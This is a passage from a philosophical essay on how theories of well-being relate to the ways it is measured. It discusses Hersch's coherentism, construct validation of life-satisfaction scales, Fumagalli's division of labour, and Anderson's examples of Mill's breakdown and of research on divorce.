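Hersch wants philosophers and social scientists to work on well-being in a similar way, repeatedly adjusting theories and measures to fit each other. He calls this well-being coherentism and contrasts it with foundationalism and operationalism.

Foundationalists think that philosophers should first work out what well-being is and that scientists should then find a way to measure it. Hersch objects that philosophers are unlikely to agree on a foundation soon. He also objects that foundationalists ignore the coordination problem, because they assume that philosophers can finish their part of the work without learning anything from attempts at measurement. He thinks that even philosophers who look for a standard that is neutral between theories make this assumption, since they are still looking for something to put underneath the measures. (He includes some of his own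 earlier work in this criticism.)

Philosophers' long disagreement is a good practical reason not to wait for them, but it doesn't settle whether foundationalists are right about how we could know what well-being is. The coordination problem is a better objection, but a hedonist can reply that she already knows that well-being is pleasure and only has trouble measuring it. She would then face a coordination problem about pleasure, which is at least as hard to put on a scale as heat. Even if she solved it, by building something like an air thermometer for pleasure, she still would not have learned whether pleasure is the only thing that is good for people.

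Operationalists define a concept by the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who coined the term in 1927, wrote that strictly speaking two ways of measuring length involve two concepts. Applied to well-being, this would mean that a life satisfaction survey and a diary of moods measure different things, and that nobody has to explain how either relates to what is good for people. Hersch grants that few social scientists are so strict, since most of them check their questionnaires against each other. But many avoid that explanation by claiming to measure only economic output or subjective well-being. This claim is hard to maintain, and Hersch quotes a 2014 report on policy that promised to focus on subjective well-being, "or what, for short, we shall often simply call 'wellbeing'".

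Hersch accepts that we can learn a lot that is valuable about what raises satisfaction scores in this way. He objects that we learn nothing about well-being itself until someone explains how the scores relate to it, which is in effect premise 2.

The philosopher Nicole Hassoun defends foundationalism against coherentists. She thinks that scientists who do not start from a well-justified theory will choose bad measures, such as a poverty index that combined three indicators with no stated reason for choosing those three or weighting them as it did. Hersch answers that she found these faults without relying on any theory of poverty. He is right that people can recognise a bad measure before they have a theory, but they still need some view of what matters. For example, Hassoun criticises a World Bank measure for showing how a population is doing on average, which is a fault only if we want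 to know how individuals are doing.

To show how revision might work, Hersch starts from Alexandrova's view that "well-being" means different things in different contexts. A paediatrician and an official running a poverty programme may each be right to use a standard that would be useless to the other. If so, much research can do without a general concept of well-being. But a government that has to divide its budget between children and old people needs some way to compare their well-being. Hersch concludes that a general measure is needed only for such comparisons. It could be fairly crude, because it would not have to assess how well any particular person is doing.

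That is a sensible suggestion, but Hersch reached it by thinking about what governments have to decide, not in response to any finding about well-being. He revised the purpose of the measure without revising any theory of what is good for people. A hedonist and a perfectionist could both accept his suggestion and still disagree about whether money for old people should be spent on making them comfortable or keeping them active. Hersch says that coherentism may turn out to be a dead end, and that we can find out only by trying.

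### Construct validation

Psychologists already have a procedure that seems to fit Hersch's description. It is called construct validation, and Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or satisfaction. To find out whether a questionnaire measures a construct, psychologists check whether its scores are related to other data in the way they would expect. For example, people who score high on a new satisfaction questionnaire should also score high on older ones, and their friends should agree that they are satisfied. If the results are not as expected, psychologists can change the questionnaire or their theory of the construct.

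Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, think the procedure is defensible in principle and compare it to Chang's account of thermometry. They describe tests of the Satisfaction With Life Scale by Diener and his colleagues. One statistical factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in people's answers to the five statements, which suggested that all five measured the same thing. The scores correlated more strongly with other measures of people's judgments about their lives than with measures of feelings or self-esteem. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, the scores correlated at 0.43 with interview ratings of how active they were and how far they directed their own learning. Whether this last correlation supports the scale depends heavily on what researchers expect. Someone who thinks an idle, incurious old man can be perfectly satisfied with his life would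 not count a low correlation against the scale.

Alexandrova and Haybron argue that one way psychologists avoid theory in practice is by accepting any correlations that look plausible. Money, health, friendship and work all tend to correlate with measures of well-being, so a questionnaire can hardly fail this test. If relationships matter more than money on one measure, and money matters more than relationships on another, both could pass, although at most one of them has the proportions right. Psychologists can't easily say in advance how strongly well-being should correlate with money, because they want to use the measure to find that out.

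Some researchers consider life evaluations, such as ladder ratings, a better measure of well-being than questions about feelings because the evaluations correlate more strongly with income and good government. But in a 2010 study by Diener and others, feelings were more closely related than life evaluations to whether people had friends to count on, had learned something new, and had been treated with respect the day before. Alexandrova and Haybron note that if hedonism is true, well-being may not depend very much on income and government. The correlations do not settle whether to accept that conclusion or reject the questions about feelings.

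The other way to avoid theory is to let statistics choose the questions. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a popular measure of mood, asks people how far each of 20 words describes their feelings. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and used statistical tests to remove those that made little difference to the results. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but nothing about joy, sadness or tranquillity. Most people would think tranquillity matters more than alertness to how someone's life is going, but the procedure didn't require anyone to consider this.

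Alexandrova and Haybron propose that measures should also have normative validity, meaning that a measure should reflect what is important about the thing it measures. Psychologists should explain briefly in their papers why their construct matters for well-being, and it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being gives its construct any importance. This would improve questionnaires. But philosophers disagree about how much life satisfaction matters, so they would also disagree about whether a measure of it was normatively valid, whereas Regnault's opponents could accept his test without first agreeing with him about heat.

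### Could a survey refute a theory of the good?

Some people doubt that questionnaires measure well-being. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, ask whether construct validation could reassure them. They imagine a researcher who thinks that students do well by developing their talents, and who measures this by asking how far they have discovered themselves. She expects high scorers to spend more time with their friends and to be less prone to depression. Instead, they spend less time with friends and are depressed as often as anyone else. A hedonist's scale, however, correlates well with satisfaction, income and social life. By the usual standards of construct validation, the hedonist seems to have the better theory of what students' well-being is.

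Many moral philosophers would reject this conclusion because they think we find out what well-being is by argument and thought experiment, so no pattern in a survey could decide between hedonism and perfectionism. A perfectionist of this kind could agree that the hedonist's measure is excellent but deny that it measures well-being. Lange and Grünbaum point out that passing a test gives us confidence in a theory only if the theory could have failed, and these philosophers deny that a theory of well-being could fail a survey. So construct validation can answer a sceptic only if she already agrees that empirical evidence can give us reason to revise theories of well-being.

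Hersch's claim that sciences make progress through revision does not answer the sceptic. The NYU slides quote Chang's advice to take coherentism "as a philosophy of progress, rather than justification", but the sceptic thinks progress would mean designing better scales for the correct theory. She can agree that repeated revision worked for temperature and deny that it would work for something partly evaluative.

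Lange and Grünbaum do not say which side is right. They think that researchers who revise theories of well-being in light of surveys may neglect that well-being is a value, and that philosophers who forbid such revision cut themselves off from science and give governments no good reason to trust any measure. The second problem seems smaller than they suggest. A perfectionist could still help psychologists measure how well people are developing their talents, but she could not use the results to persuade a hedonist that this was worth measuring.

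The example of the students also supports the sceptic more than Lange and Grünbaum allow. The claim that well-being consists in developing one's talents implies nothing about how much time students spend with friends. The researcher must have added a psychological assumption, that students who develop their talents become more sociable, and the survey counts against that assumption. It gives her a reason to revise her theory of well-being only if she also thinks that lonely or depressed students are doing badly. She may well think so, and then the survey should trouble her. But this is another judgment about who is doing well, and the hedonist's neat correlations do not support it.

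*Foundationalism About Wellbeing Measurement* (2025) defends the view that only philosophical reflection can show what the fundamental constituents of well-being are, and that knowledge about the causes and correlates of well-being measures is irrelevant to this. It argues that coherentism can't work as intended without committing the naturalistic fallacy, which critics also accused Harris of committing. The researcher who studied the students can escape the charge by openly including among her premises the judgment that depression is bad for people, because she then isn't deriving a conclusion about value from facts alone. But she must defend that judgment with something other than further correlations. The charge is therefore serious for anyone who hopes that measures alone could correct a theory of well-being. A more modest coherentist, who only wants philosophers to keep the data in mind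 when they reflect, can avoid it.

### Fumagalli's division of labour

In *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, Fumagalli (2022) proposes a position between foundationalism and coherentism. Philosophers would still provide general theories of well-being, and scientists would still base their measures on them. But philosophers should make their theories relevant to how scientists study well-being in practice, and researchers could sometimes use more than one theory to evaluate a policy.

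He has several doubts about coherentism. Many combinations of theories and findings fit together, and coherentists have not explained how to choose between them. Economists and psychologists might each fit theory to findings within their own discipline and still contradict each other. He also doubts that temperature is a useful model, since nobody who measures temperature has to show that it is worth having. The first doubt is the most serious for anyone who hopes to refute premise 4. A hedonist could adjust her theory and her mood scale until they fitted perfectly, and a perfectionist could do the same with his theory and a test of people's abilities. Neither would have any reason to change further, and they would disagree as much as before.

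Fumagalli lets ease of measurement affect which measure researchers choose, but not what they think well-being is. It is usually easier to find out what people want than what they would want if they were well informed. That may be a reason to measure actual wants in a particular survey, but it does not make it more plausible that Railton's traveller Lonnie would have benefited from the milk he craved.

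He also thinks that coherentists exaggerate how much agreement scientists need from philosophers, since the leading theories already agree that things such as health usually benefit people. He admits that the theories may disagree about a policy that makes people healthier but less happy, but replies that other approaches have the same difficulty. They do, and so his proposal gives researchers a way to continue without settling what constitutes well-being. He says that definitions of well-being should fit the best empirical findings as well as the best theories, but he denies that empirical research bears directly on what well-being is, which leaves open only an indirect bearing.

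### What could play the part of self-consistency?

Regnault's test was persuasive because people who disagreed about the nature of heat could all accept it. To revise theories of well-being in the same way, we would need a test that hedonists, perfectionists and desire theorists could all accept, and that some of their theories would fail.

The most literal equivalent of Regnault's test is to check whether questionnaires of the same type agree with each other. But more than one type could pass. Two satisfaction scales could agree closely, and so could two mood scales, while researchers still got different results from satisfaction and mood. Regnault was lucky to avoid this problem. Agreement between different types, like that between Pouillet's thermocouple and the alcohol thermometers, would be more impressive. It still would not settle what well-being is, because satisfaction and friendship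 could be perfectly correlated in a town without either being the whole of well-being.

We could also adopt Regnault's principle and insist that a person has only one level of well-being at a time. The man who rates his life at 9, unaware of his wife's affair, would then have one true score. The hedonist and the desire theorist can both accept this, because each thinks the other has the wrong number. Mercury thermometers failed Regnault's test because two of them gave different readings in the same situation, but hedonism gives only one verdict about the deceived husband, so the principle does not rule it out.

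Another possibility is reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Hersch discusses the philosopher Valerie Tiberius's account of this process and objects that it brings theories into line with people's intuitions, whereas he wants to bring theories into line with measures. Reflective equilibrium also has the same weakness as his own proposal, because a person who has no objection to the experience machine and a person who is horrified by it could reach different stable positions.

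A more promising test is whether a theory fails by its own standard when someone lives by it. Suppose a man believes that only pleasure matters, spends all his time pursuing it, and finds that he enjoys himself less than he used to. He can see by his own standard that something has gone wrong, but he may conclude only that he should pursue pleasure less directly. And someone who was blissful counting blades of grass would have no such reason to reconsider.

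### Mill's breakdown

In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), Elizabeth Anderson argues that Mill's early life tested a theory of the good, and that the theory failed. His father, James Mill, followed Jeremy Bentham, who thought that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it. James Mill educated his son at home, believing that a child who learned to associate pleasure with whatever benefits humanity, and pain with whatever harms it, would grow up useful and happy. He trained the boy to analyse everything and thought little of strong feelings.

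In 1826, when he was 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for could happen at once. He realised that he would not, and became depressed for months. He began to recover when a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel moved him to tears, and later found lasting help in Wordsworth's poetry. He decided that constant analysis had worn away the feelings his education was supposed to give him, and that people need to cultivate their feelings as well as their intellects. According to Anderson, Mill's later theory, on which some pleasures are better in kind than others, explained both his breakdown and his recovery, while his father's theory could explain neither.

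John Stuart Mill's breakdown is evidence against some of James Mill's claims about psychology. It suggests that an education like the one he gave his son does not reliably make people happy, and that feelings and poetry can matter more to happiness than he supposed. One case is not strong evidence even for this. John Stuart Mill wrote that he had been in a dull state of nerves, such as everyone occasionally has, and he might have recovered without reading Wordsworth.

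However, Mill never stopped assuming that his life was going badly when it was joyless. Bentham would have agreed, since by his standard an education that leaves a young man miserable has failed. He could have recommended poetry to Mill just as a large and dependable source of pleasure, so the breakdown did not refute the view that pleasures differ only in quantity. It also would not have troubled someone who thought that well-being consists in being useful to humanity, since Mill kept up his usual work throughout.

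Anderson could reply that a theory of the good should make sense of how people experience the things they value, and that Mill experienced some pleasures as more dignified than others. This is a reason to prefer Mill's later theory if the sense of dignity is a guide to what is good for people. A follower of Bentham would say that this sense is just one more pleasant feeling. Still, Mill's experience gave him evidence about what causes pleasure, which changed his picture of how to live as well as improving his methods. Before 1826 he might have said that a good life was one spent on reform, but afterwards he could not describe a good life without mentioning feelings he had previously neglected. He still called such a life good partly because it made him happy.

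### Two ways of studying divorce

Anderson's other example, from her *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004), is a comparison of two research programmes on divorce. The psychologist Judith Wallerstein, who began following divorced families in California in the 1970s, treated divorce mainly as a trauma and a loss. Abigail Stewart and her colleagues treated it as a change in a family's relationships, which could be good or bad for each member, and they asked about benefits as well as harms. They found distress, but also women who felt they had grown and become more independent since leaving their marriages.

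Suppose a researcher who expects the end of a marriage only to harm women writes a questionnaire whose answers range from "severely harmed" to "not harmed". A woman who is much better off without her husband will have to tick "not harmed", and more interviews with the same questionnaire would not reveal the benefit.

Stewart's findings refuted the claim that divorce only harms people. They did not show that the benefits usually outweigh the harms, or that the children benefited when their mothers did. They also depended on the judgment that personal growth and independence are good for people, which the researchers did not test. Someone who thought that being married was itself part of well-being could accept all the interview evidence and still conclude that these women's lives had become worse, even though the women had come to enjoy them.

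Anderson thinks values harm science when they decide the answer in advance, and she does not object to either team merely for having them. Stewart's team could have found that divorce did only harm, if nobody had reported any benefits, but researchers who looked only for harm could not have found a benefit. That is a good reason to prefer Stewart's approach, and people who disagree about divorce could accept it, much as physicists who disagreed about heat could accept Regnault's test. But someone still has to sort the answers. If a woman says she no longer has to ask anyone before she makes a decision, a researcher has to judge whether to record this as independence or as loneliness. The researcher can ask her which it is, and she will probably know how she feels, but a perfectionist and a hedonist may give her answer different weight.
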